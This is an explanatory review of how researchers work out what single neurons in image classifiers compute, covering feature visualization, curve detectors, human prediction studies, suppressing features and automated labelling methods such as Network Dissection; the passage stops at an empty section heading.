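# Working out what individual neurons in a vision network compute, and rebuilding the network from the answers

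## What a neuron in a vision network is, and what it means to say what it computes

An image classifier is a program that takes in a photograph and outputs a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Since about 2012 the best classifiers have been neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions. The constants in these chains are called weights, and a training procedure adjusts them slightly after each batch of labelled photographs. Engineers choose the shape of the chain but not the weights, so nobody decides what a given element in the middle of the chain will respond to. Mechanistic interpretability is the field in which researchers try to work this out by reverse engineering the trained network. One way to check their findings is to use them to build a network, or a piece of one, and see whether it works.

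### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores a colour photograph as three grids of numbers, one each for the brightness of red, green and blue. Most research on single neurons in vision networks concerns convolutional networks, whose basic component is the filter, a small grid of weights that slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. If the total is negative, the network replaces it with zero. This last step is called ReLU (rectified linear unit). Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

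Take a grey image, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a 3-by-3 filter with a bias of −0.5:

| Row | Filter weights | Patch, dark left and bright right | Its mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | −1, 0, +1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Middle | −1, 0, +1 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Bottom | −1, 0, +1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 |

For the patch with the bright right side, the right column contributes 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.6, the left column subtracts 0.4, and the bias subtracts 0.5. The total is 1.7, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The mirror image gives 0.4 − 2.6 − 0.5 = −2.7, which ReLU turns into 0. An evenly grey patch also gives 0, and so does a faint edge whose right side is only 0.1 brighter than the left, because the two columns together contribute 0.3, less than the 0.5 the bias subtracts. This filter therefore gives a positive number only for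 vertical edges that are bright on the right and reasonably strong.

Sliding the filter over the image produces a grid of such numbers, called an activation map. A filter and its map form one channel, and a layer usually has dozens or hundreds of channels. Since the same weights apply at every position, a channel measures the same thing everywhere, and researchers usually treat it as one neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) follows this convention, though its term "unit" covers any single number that can be computed from the input, including a weighted combination of several neurons. Researchers who need one activation per image can take the average or maximum of the map.

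The next layer works in the same way, except that its input is the stack of activation maps from the layer below. A 3-by-3 filter there has nine weights for every channel beneath it, so with 192 channels below it has 1,728. The activation a of neuron k at position p is

a(k, p) = ReLU( b(k) + Σ w(k, c, d) · a(c, p + d) )

where b is the bias, w is a weight, and the sum runs over every channel c in the layer below and every offset d within the filter's grid. A positive weight means that activity in the earlier neuron, at that offset, pushes the later neuron up; a negative weight means that it pushes the later neuron down.

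Between some layers the network shrinks the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest number in each 2-by-2 block, and later filters cover progressively more of the photograph. At the end, a weighted sum over the last channels gives a score for each class. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. With three classes, scores of 3, 1 and 0 become probabilities of roughly 84, 11 and 4 per cent.

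Three networks recur in this research. InceptionV1, which a Google team published in 2014, runs filters of several sizes side by side within each block. It has around 10,000 neurons. The Circuits thread, a series of articles that the online journal Distill began in 2020, describes this as few enough for a group of people to go through one at a time. ResNet-50, from Microsoft in 2015, has fifty layers with weights. Each of its blocks adds its output to its input, so information can also bypass the block. The vision transformer, from Google in 2020, cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and mixes information between patches by an operation called attention. Its neurons are in small networks between the attention steps, and each have one activation per patch.

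### Which images, which weights, which consequences

The question "what does this neuron do?" can mean what activates the neuron, how its weights produce that activation, or where its output goes, and none of these answers follows from the others. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020), the essay that opened the Circuits thread, describes one neuron in the later middle layers of InceptionV1 as a car detector. Pictures of cars activate it. Its weights produce that activation by adding up signals from window neurons in the upper part of the filter and wheel neurons in the lower part. The next layer contains no comparable car neuron, and the signal goes to several neurons that respond mainly to dogs.

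Start with the images. Oikarinen and colleagues write the relation as a function

x → f_k^{0:l}(x)

where x is the image, f^{0:l} is the part of the network from the input up to layer l, and k picks out one neuron in that layer. An explanation of the neuron, on their definition, is a human-interpretable approximation of this function. The word "approximation" matters, because the exact function is already available: anyone who has the weights can compute the activation for any image. What is missing is a version that a person can follow and use to predict the number. Such a version has to cover the images that leave the neuron at zero as well as the ones that activate it.

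Knowing which images a neuron responds to is not enough to establish how the weights produce the response. InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to dogs' heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues traced them back to two separate pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which merge only at the end. They point out that the network could have used a much cruder neuron that adds up eyes, fur and snout wherever they appear. The two designs would probably give similar activations on ordinary photographs of dogs, so telling them apart would take an odd picture, such as one with the eyes below the snout.

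To ask what later layers do with a neuron, one sets its activation to some value z by hand, leaves the rest of its layer as it was, and watches the output. In the notation of Oikarinen and colleagues this is the function

z → f^{l+1:L}(z, f_{¬k}^{0:l}(x))

with L for the last layer and ¬k for all the neurons in layer l other than k. The image x is still in the formula, so the same change in z may alter the answer for one photograph and make no difference to another. Most published descriptions concern only the images that activate a neuron, and the evaluation methods of Oikarinen and colleagues do too. They nevertheless consider the effect on the output equally important, and think that an ideal explanation would describe both.

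The distinction is older than modern vision networks. In *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, Sejnowski and Lehky (1987) trained a network to estimate how strongly a surface curved and in which direction, regardless of where the light came from. The network had 122 input units, 27 middle units and 24 output units, and it was trained on 2,000 computer-made images of smoothly shaded surfaces. After about 40,000 presentations, its outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values. Sejnowski and Lehky then examined which patterns of light would drive the middle units. Most of these units had elongated excitatory and inhibitory regions, much like the cells in the visual cortex that neuroscientists had long taken for detectors of edges and bars, even though the training images had no sharp boundaries. Only the connections to the output units revealed what the middle units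 contributed. Some carried the direction of greatest curvature, others carried whether the surface bulged or caved in, and a few seemed to carry the ratio of the two principal curvatures.

Sejnowski and Lehky named this pattern of outgoing connections the "projective field", by analogy with the receptive field on the input side. A year later, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, concluded that receptive fields alone are a poor guide to a neuron's function. They could interpret the outgoing connections because their network was tiny and they had fixed the meaning of the output units themselves. A neuron in the middle of InceptionV1, by contrast, feeds into other neurons that also need explaining. Their warning about receptive fields still applies to rebuilding a network. Calling the middle units of the shape-from-shading network "edge detectors" was not false,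 since edges and bars would have activated them, but a replacement that gave zero wherever there was no edge would have output zero on the images the network was meant to process.

### Neurons first, then the weights between them

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, laid out a programme for the whole job in a talk of about 2020. Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, compares a trained network to a program full of variables such as is_line, is_curve and is_dog whose definitions are all question marks. His plan for filling them in has two steps:

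1. Correctly understand all the neurons.
2. Understand the weights connecting them.

A reader can't interpret a weight of 0.8 between neuron 57 in one layer and neuron 212 in the next without knowing what both neurons respond to. First-layer weights are the exception because they apply directly to pixels, which is why researchers often look at them and rarely at the weights of other layers.

At the time, Olah's group understood, by its own judgement, about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80 per cent coverage in the early layers. Olah said that no one understood any non-trivial neural network, and he challenged the field to fully understand one. Some of the remaining neurons were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things, and for these even the first step has no simple answer.

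Later work casts more doubt on whether neurons are the right parts to study. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists neurons among the obvious structural components that often fail to match meaningful roles, and treats the choice of parts as a core open problem. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), a paper on language models, argues that the main alternative, splitting a layer's activations into patterns, has not yet captured the network's actual mechanism in a fully satisfactory way. It favours splitting up the weights instead. If that is right, Olah's plan needs different parts, though it would still make sense to identify the parts before reading the connections between them.

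Philosophers of science had worked out a similar procedure for biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* gives one standard definition of a mechanism: entities and activities organized so that they regularly produce certain changes from start to finish. In a 1993 book, William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described how scientists discover mechanisms by taking a system apart, on paper or in the laboratory, and assigning each operation to the part that performs it. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), applies this to neural networks in three stages. Decomposition breaks the network into parts and operations, localization matches the operations to the parts, and recomposition assembles what the researcher has learned into a working model.

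Biologists can explain a mechanism without rebuilding it. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation*, stress that life scientists reason about mechanisms with diagrams and simulations as well as sentences, but a diagram of a cell does not work as a cell. Rebuilding is easier with neural networks, because a researcher who claims to know how part of one works can write numbers into an empty network and run it on the same images as the original.

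Rabiza takes an objection to the whole approach from the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who argued in 2020 that when a program's functional units are tiny, simple and very numerous, a map of them does not make the program transparent. Rabiza replies that larger units, such as groups of connected neurons or patterns of activation, make a better map, but grants that some of what happens at the level of single neurons may stay obscure. This reply seems fair for part of a network but less convincing for a complete one, because ten thousand correct descriptions, wired together, could be as hard to follow as the original network. Sejnowski and Lehky saw the same problem in brain modelling, where a model that includes everything known about the nervous system is likely to be as incomprehensible as the nervous system itself.

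### Why rebuild, and out of what

The main reason to rebuild the network is that descriptions of neurons are easy to believe. A dozen photographs of dogs labeled "dog detector" look convincing, but they don't show what the neuron does with the other million images. A working replacement has to produce a number for every image. Olah suggested that his group could check that it was not fooling itself by reimplementing neurons, or by editing the network and seeing whether the predicted errors appeared. When the group removed a neuron for right-facing heads and necks, the network began to misclassify animals that faced right.

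Some people want the rebuilt network for its own sake. A post on the forum LessWrong, *reverse engineering using interpretability*, sketches a proposal in which developers train a large model they do not trust, use automated tools to describe its components in words, and build a new model from the descriptions. If this worked, the developers would have reason to believe the descriptions of the new model, because they had built it to match them. They could also change any description they disliked before building the new model. The proposal depends on descriptions good enough to build from.

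Whether a rebuilt network shows that its builder understands the original depends on what the builder worked from. Copying the weights gives a perfect replica but takes no understanding. Training a second network to imitate the original's outputs is hardly better, since the training procedure finds the new weights and leaves them unexplained. Matching outputs alone are therefore not evidence of understanding.

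Writing the weights by hand is far more demanding, because the builder must understand an algorithm well enough to choose numbers that carry it out. This requires knowing how the weights produce the activations, as well as which images do. Olah's group wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights across five layers to create a set of neurons that respond to curves. Rabiza presents the result as a successful recomposition and concludes that the decomposition was accurate because the handwritten curve detectors resemble the original ones. That inference is open to challenge, since different weights can give similar responses.

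A builder can also leave nearly all the trained weights in place and replace individual neurons with their descriptions. The builder removes a neuron's own computation, has a person, a formula or another model predict its activation from the description and the current input, and passes the predicted number to the next layer. *Can We Partially Rewrite Transformers in Natural Language?* describes an attempt to do this in a language model, with a second language model making the predictions. This method requires knowing only which inputs activate each neuron and how strongly, so success would count towards Olah's goal of understanding the neurons but would leave the weights between them unexplained.

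Describing how strongly a neuron activates is the hard part. For the edge filter above, the description "vertical edges, bright on the right" is enough to tell that the first patch activates the neuron, but not how strongly. The next layer multiplies the activation by its trained weights, so the value for that patch has to be close to 1.7.

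## Finding the images that activate a neuron

To predict a neuron's activation, researchers first need a rough idea of which images activate it. They get this in three main ways: sorting a large collection of photographs by the activation each one produces, synthesizing an image that maximizes the activation, and drawing test images that differ in a single property. None of these requires interpreting the neuron's weights.

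### Sorting photographs

Sorting needs only the network and a pile of photographs, typically the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the labelled collection behind most of these classifiers. The researcher then

1. runs every photograph through the network and stores the neuron's activation map;
2. reduces each map to its average or maximum;
3. sorts the photographs by this number and looks for what the top few, often nine, have in common.

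The advantage of this method is that it uses real photographs, the kind of input the network normally gets. But a photograph contains many things at once. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to curves, but many of its top-ranked photographs show clocks, so a researcher who looked only at those photographs could easily conclude that it detects clocks. The collection may also lack images of other things that activate the neuron. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2020), in *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron*, point out that outsiders often don't know what data a network learned from, and that even the full training set covers only a small part of the possible inputs.

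Because a neuron's total before ReLU is a weighted sum, the researcher can narrow down which part of a photograph is responsible by tracing the largest terms back to a region of the image. In the clock photographs, these terms come from the curves. The top images still account for only a small share of a neuron's effect on the network, which is a separate limitation.

### Synthesizing an image by gradient ascent

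Feature visualization replaces the search through photographs with an optimization problem. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán write it as

x* = arg max over x of [ f(x) + R(x) ]

where x is an image, f(x) is the neuron's activation and R(x), the regularizer, is a score for how much x looks like a real picture. The program starts from random noise and calculates the gradient, which gives, for every pixel value, how fast the total would rise if that value went up slightly. It changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the total, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The weights stay fixed throughout.

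The edge filter from the previous section has weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. Without a regularizer, the gradient of its total before ReLU is the list of weights, so every step darkens the left column and brightens the right one. This continues until the left is black, the right is white and the activation reaches its maximum of 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The middle column keeps the noise it started with.

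In a deep network, adversarial patterns are a larger problem than leftover noise. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the usual explanation that plain gradient ascent produces these patterns, which are slight changes to many pixels that greatly change an activation but mean nothing to a viewer. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose that changing any one of them by one unit changes the activation by 0.01. Shifting every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the activation then adds about 15 to it, although nobody would see the difference. Gradient ascent can therefore raise the activation as well with thousands of these small changes as by producing a recognizable dog.

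The regularizer is meant to rule out such solutions. Some versions penalize extreme pixel values or large differences between neighbouring pixels, and others blur the image between steps. Jitter shifts the image by a few pixels before each step, so a pattern lasts only if it activates the neuron at several positions. The strongest approach searches over the inputs of a second network trained to generate realistic pictures, so every candidate looks natural.

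The finished image reflects the regularizer as well as the neuron, and a viewer can't tell which is responsible for what. But a visualization can separate what activates a neuron from what usually appears alongside it, which photographs cannot do. If a neuron responds to curves and not to clock hands, adding hands to the image doesn't increase the activation, so gradient ascent doesn't favor them.

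A second drawback is that the method searches for a maximum activation that ordinary photographs rarely approach. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán therefore look for a varied set of images whose activation lies in a chosen range. For the "volcano" output of CaffeNet, an early image classifier, their samples at high activation show volcanoes with plenty of lava and smoke, while those at low activation show volcanoes with much less of both. A single best image would not have shown this gradation.

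### Tuning curves and the curve detectors

The third procedure comes from neuroscience. The researcher picks a property, such as orientation, draws a series of images that differ only in that property, and plots the neuron's activation against it to get a tuning curve. Any change in activation must then come from that property. However, the researcher has to guess the property first, and nobody can draw every shape that might matter.

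The most thorough use of all three procedures on one group of neurons is a 2020 study from the Circuits thread. It examined ten apparent curve detectors in 3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. The team chose curves because researchers already accepted that networks contain edge detectors, and curve detectors seemed a modest step further.

The group first used feature visualization, which produced a curve for every neuron in the family, even when they added a term that rewarded variety among the images. The images also showed small lines at right angles to the curve. The group called this "combing" and offered several possible explanations, including the spokes of wheels and a side effect of how the network builds the detectors, but did not settle on one.

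The group then looked at photographs across the whole range of activations instead of only the highest. Neuron 379, which it studied most closely, has an activation above zero in 11 per cent of cases. Photographs that activate it strongly contain curves like the one in its visualization, while those that activate it weakly contain curves that are too flat or slightly rotated. Photographs with activations around zero mostly show straight lines or no arcs. The most negative values before ReLU come from curves rotated by more than 45 degrees.

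To guard against confirmation bias, one member of the group sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without knowing the activations. The labels matched the activations well. But strong activations are so rare that most of the neuron's nonzero outputs are weak, and the labels are least reliable for weak activations. Weighted by activation, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of the neuron's output. The group attributes the other 45 per cent to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the neuron by mistake, and a closer look at the contributions revealed faint curves in many of the "unrelated" images. This explanation is plausible, but 45 per cent is a large share of the output to explain this way.

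The tuning experiments were more controlled. When the group rotated photographs, each neuron's activation followed a bell curve around its preferred orientation. As one neuron's activation fell, the next one's rose, so the family covered nearly the full circle. The group then drew curves, varying both orientation and radius. Some of these simple drawings drove a neuron 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset, far more than one would expect for pictures so unlike the training photographs. The neurons responded to a wide range of radii. Tight curves activated them over a wider range of orientations than shallow ones, since a tighter bend contains more orientations. Changing the colour or brightness, or filling in the shape, made little difference.

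To check whether the neurons respond to any shape with an edge at the right angle, the group tested them on corners made of two straight lines. A corner activated a neuron when either line matched the tangent of the neuron's preferred curve, and most strongly when both roughly did. Activation rose with each step as the group gradually rounded the corners off. Straight edges, which are curves of infinite radius, gave a partial response in a narrow band of orientations. These results fit a neuron that measures how closely a shape resembles one particular curve. The label "curve detector" therefore leaves out responses to corners and straight edges that a replacement for the neuron would have to reproduce.

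Very small changes in orientation or radius sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations, so the responses are somewhat more fragile than the smooth tuning curves suggest. Relying on drawings alone can also lead to the wrong description. In drawings, one neuron in the next layer, 4a, looked like a curve detector with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. The photographs showed that it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle.

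The group expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months, though it says it understood the basics at first glance.

### An electrophysiologist's approach to AlexNet

Two years earlier, in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) had run one fixed test on all of AlexNet instead of examining a few neurons in depth. AlexNet's success in 2012 started the current wave of image classifiers. The test came from experiments on V4, a middle stage of the primate visual system, and consisted of 362 images of 51 simple closed shapes, drawn in white on black at up to eight rotations each. Pospisil and colleagues recorded the responses of 22,096 units, counting each processing stage within a layer separately.

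To every unit they fitted the same formula. It scores a piece of a shape's boundary by its curvature c and by its angular position a around the centre of the shape:

exp( −(c − μ_c)² / 2σ_c² ) · exp( −(a − μ_a)² / 2σ_a² )

Here μ_c and μ_a are the preferred curvature and position, and the two σ values set how quickly the response falls off. For unit 113 in the second convolutional layer, the best fit was a sharp bulge at the upper left. This is a description in the strict sense because it gives a number for each shape, which makes its accuracy easy to measure. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with the actual responses to white shapes on a black background, accounting for about 61 per cent of the variation.

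Two controls suggest that the fits are real. When Pospisil and colleagues shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, 99 per cent of units fell below a correlation of 0.07. In a network with random weights, only about 14 per cent of units exceeded 0.5, and none matched the trained network's best units, so architecture alone doesn't produce the tuning. The match with the brain was close but incomplete. Before correction for noise in the biological recordings, correlations were somewhat higher in most layers of AlexNet than in 109 V4 neurons. After the correction, the typical V4 neuron fitted the formula better than the typical unit in any layer.

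Drawn stimuli show their limits more clearly here than in the curve study. Across the network, 13 per cent of units gave zero for every shape, and another 7 per cent responded to just one. In the last layers, photographs produced a range of responses two to three times as wide as the shapes did. For some, but not all, of the units with V4-like tuning, mostly in the middle layers, the photographs that activated them best were consistent with a preference for object boundaries. A unit can fit a formula well on 362 shapes and still respond to something else in photographs.

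### Can people predict a neuron's response from such images?

The curve study relied on experts who spent months studying ten neurons. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked what people can learn from the images alone. Each participant saw reference images for a neuron in InceptionV1, some that activate it strongly and some that activate it least. They then chose which of two new photographs activates it strongly, so guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

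In the main experiment, ten participants answered correctly 82 per cent of the time with feature visualizations and 92 per cent of the time with photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline. Participants also answered 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment with 23 participants confirmed the advantage of photographs. With a single reference image, accuracy fell to 65 per cent for visualizations and 73 per cent for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and neurons that earlier researchers had singled out as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones.

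Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task on a much larger scale to test whether bigger networks are easier to interpret. They might be, since a network with more neurons has less need to use the same one for several purposes. The study used more than 1,900 crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, 767 neurons and nine networks. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and the training sets from about a million images to 400 million. With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80 per cent for all nine. None of the newer networks gave higher accuracy than InceptionV1. For every network, photographs again helped participants more than visualizations did.

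The task on which participants scored 80 per cent was easy, because the two test photographs were the most extreme in the whole dataset. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with less extreme test photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation, which is still a very strong response. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell close to chance with visualizations. The distribution of activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly, so the less extreme photographs are unlikely to involve a separate kind of behaviour. The participants had learned to recognize little beyond the most extreme photographs.

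Even the 80 per cent figure overstates how much the strongly activating images help. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) reran the task for two of the networks, but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which should give almost no help. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0 per cent of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer. Colin and colleagues suspect that people worked by elimination, using the weakly activating references to rule out the wrong answer. Compared with these baselines instead of 50 per cent, the transformer's original 80 per cent is a better result than ResNet-50's 83 per cent.

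Other recent experiments have changed the task to make elimination harder. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes one in which the two test images are the same photograph with different regions covered, so participants have to know which region matters. Among 174 participants, both the visualization method and the network affected how often people chose correctly. However, this experiment covered only output neurons, whose meaning the class labels already fix. Colin and colleagues dropped the choice between two images and asked participants to click where in a new photograph the response would be. They analysed 13,400 answers from 377 people across this task and another in which participants described the response in words.

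Colin and colleagues tested features from sparse autoencoders rather than individual neurons. These are second networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features out of many, and the study applied them to six vision transformers. On a scale where 50 is chance, participants' clicks scored 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images. Four more general-purpose models of roughly the same size scored between 71 and 80. The more a model's features concentrated on small regions of the image, the better people did. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since participants felt surest about DINOv2, the model with the lowest click score. Colin and colleagues also conclude that a model's performance on standard tasks is unrelated to how interpretable it is, but with only six models, only a very strong correlation would show up.

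### How much a maximum can reveal

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) ask what feature visualization could guarantee in principle. They assume ideal conditions, in which the method finds the exact images with the highest and lowest activation and reports both values. A user must then predict the activation for any other image. Guessing the midpoint every time limits the error to half the distance between the lowest and highest values. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no strategy can guarantee a smaller error. Nor can the user reliably tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

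The proof relies on the fact that very different functions can have the same extremes. If the weights in the edge filter's right column change from 1, 1, 1 to 2.8, 0.1, 0.1, the same images still give the highest and lowest totals before ReLU, and those totals are still 2.5 and −3.5. But for a patch that is black except for a white pixel in the top right corner, the original filter gives 0.5 and the changed one gives 2.3, a difference no one could have predicted from the visualizations.

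Knowing that the network has been trained, or that its function consists of flat pieces joined together, as in a network of weighted sums and ReLUs, doesn't help guarantee that a search will find the images that activate a neuron. A guarantee requires very strong assumptions, such as that the activation is a linear function of a single number. If the user knows that the activation can change only very slowly from one image to the next, they can at least tell which extreme is closer.

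These worst-case results show that for any neuron there could be another with the same visualizations and quite different behaviour. They don't show how often training produces such pairs. The 82 per cent in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues suggests that visualizations of real neurons carry some information, at least about the extremes.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. For each output class, they compared the activations that its visualization causes in every layer with those caused by photographs of the same class. Through the first two thirds of the network, these activations were no more similar than those caused by photographs of different classes. The similarity increased only in the last third. A synthetic image can therefore activate the same output neuron through largely different activations in earlier layers, which makes it weak evidence of how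 the network processes photographs. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations are misleading while its behaviour on photographs barely changes. They recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses, not to confirm them.

### Neurons activated by what is missing

Top-ranked images also don't show when a neuron is active partly because something is *not* in the picture, which negative weights make possible. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) calls this an encoded absence. It defines a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept in a given image if adding the concept to that image lowers the neuron's activation.

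A neuron can detect one concept in the absence of another if it has a source of positive input and a negative weight from a neuron that detects the unwanted concept. In ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues found a neuron that helps identify Border Collies. Features of Border Collies activate it, and features of Leonbergers, another dog breed, suppress it. The highest-ranked photographs would all show Border Collie features and no Leonberger features, because Leonberger features would keep an image from reaching the top. Maximizing the activation by gradient ascent also removes the suppressing features, because they lower the activation. The bottom of the ranking doesn't reveal the suppressing features either if the researcher records activations after ReLU, which turns both strong suppression and the lack of any response into zero.

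The remedy is to look for the lowest total before ReLU, either by ranking patches of photographs or by running the optimization downhill. Hesse and colleagues tested whether this finds real suppressors. For each neuron in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 photographs that activate it most, pasted a small patch into a random corner and measured the average activation again:

| Patch pasted into the corner | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
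|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

A least-activating patch removes most of a neuron's response to a photograph, even though the rest of the photograph is unchanged, while a random patch has little effect. The effect was statistically significant for all 512 neurons tested in VGG19, an older convolutional network, for 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and for 615 of 768 in a vision transformer. It was weaker in the middle layers of ResNet-50.

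The broad definition makes the near-universal counts less surprising. Even the edge filter qualifies, since brightness on its left side lowers its activation. The size of the drop is more informative, because it shows that a description based only on top images could predict a strong response where the neuron gives almost none. The effect on the final classification is harder to judge. Pasting eight suppressing patches into a photograph changed ResNet-50's classification in 84 per cent of cases, against 8 per cent for random patches, but the suppressing patches also contain things that activate other neurons. When Hesse and colleagues allowed only suppression, the figures were 8.2 per cent for suppressing patches and 3.5 per cent for random ones.

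Encoded absences are also a reason to reinterpret the elimination strategy that Colin and colleagues found. Their participants still had the images that activate the neuron least, and those images may show what suppresses it. If so, some of the success that Colin and colleagues treat as a flaw in the task may reflect knowledge of the neuron that its top-ranked images cannot provide.

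## Describing a neuron in words or formulas

A person looking at sorted photographs, synthesized images or drawn shapes still has to decide what the images have in common. This is slow for a network with ten thousand neurons, and two people may give different answers. Since 2017, researchers have built programs that describe neurons automatically. The earliest choose one label from a list. Later ones output logical formulas, sentences or weighted sums, and some of the most recent also test their descriptions on new images.

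### Labels and logical formulas

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared neurons with Broden, a collection of photographs in which people had marked more than a thousand objects, parts, materials and other concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each neuron, their program does the following:

1. It runs all the photographs through the network and finds the threshold that the neuron's activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of image positions.
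2. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the photograph and marks every pixel above the threshold.
3. For each concept, it counts the pixels that the neuron and the concept share across the dataset, and divides by the number of pixels that belong to at least one of them.
4. It gives the neuron the concept with the highest score, provided the score is above 0.04.

The ratio in step 3 is called intersection over union (IoU). Suppose a neuron marks 1,000 pixels, dogs cover 800, and 600 belong to both. The union is 1,000 + 800 − 600 = 1,200 pixels, so the score is 600/1,200 = 0.5. The cut-off is only 0.04. With regions of the same sizes, about 70 shared pixels would make the neuron a "dog detector", even though 93 per cent of the pixels it marks would lie on something else. Bau and colleagues mainly wanted to compare networks, and the order of the networks stayed the same under other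 cut-offs. But a label with such a low score is a weak claim about a single neuron.

Crowdworkers checked the labels by looking at the image regions that most activate each neuron in an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted an earlier, human-written description for 194 of the 256 neurons, and they accepted the program's label for 71 per cent of those 194, or about 54 per cent of the layer. The corresponding share of the first layer was only 22 per cent, because Broden has too few words for the simple colours and textures that matter there. The program can't name anything missing from its list. It chose "crosswalk" for one neuron that a person had described as detecting horizontal lines.

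Bau and colleagues also tested whether it makes sense to label single neurons. They replaced the 256 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, which loses no information, and the number of distinct concepts that matched fell by 80 per cent. Individual neurons therefore match nameable concepts much more often than random mixtures do.

A single label is still too simple for many neurons. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the threshold and the IoU score but let the program join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. In the example above, 400 of the neuron's pixels lie outside dogs. If 300 of those lie on cats, and cats cover 350 pixels in all, the neuron and "dog OR cat" share 900 pixels out of a union of 1,250. This raises the score from 0.5 to 0.72.

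The program can't try every formula because there are far too many, so it uses beam search. It keeps the ten best single concepts, extends each with every other concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this until the formulas contain up to ten concepts. In a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, Network Dissection's method labels neuron 106 "bullring", with a score of 0.05. A ten-concept formula scores 0.17 and shows that the neuron responds to many kinds of sports field, including tennis courts and baseball fields, but not football fields.

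The average score across the layer rose from 0.059 for single labels to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, and longer formulas added little. This is a clear improvement, but the fit is still poor. At a score of 0.099, a neuron's region and its formula's region would share only 18 per cent of their pixels if the two regions were equally large.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of the neurons by hand. They judged that 69 per cent had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated things, which a formula can only list with OR. Even some of the meaningful formulas needed a person to interpret them. One neuron had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and Mu and Andreas recognized that these things all have vertical rails, which Broden has no label for.

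Both methods also reduce a neuron's activation to a yes or no, counting only the top 0.5 per cent of positions as a yes. The curve detector 379 from the previous section is active in 11 per cent of cases, so a description fitted in this way would ignore about 95 per cent of the cases where it is active. To address this, Biagio La Rosa, Leilani Gilpin and Roberto Capobianco proposed clustered compositional explanations in 2023, a method that divides a neuron's activations into ranges from weak to strong and searches for a separate formula for each range. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) object in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* that weak activations may give ambiguous descriptions, a difficulty the curve study also ran into.

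INVERT, by Kirill Bykov and colleagues, removes the threshold and needs only a list of what each photograph contains, with no outlines. Its score, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a random photograph with the concept activates the neuron more strongly than a random photograph without it. If two dog photographs give activations of 5 and 3, and two photographs without dogs give 4 and 1, the dog photograph has the higher activation in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. INVERT can search for formulas as well as single labels.

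The AUC depends only on the order of the activations, so multiplying them all by ten wouldn't change it. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) add in *LINE* that the AUC often reaches its maximum and then can't distinguish a good description from a better one.

### Sentences and open word lists

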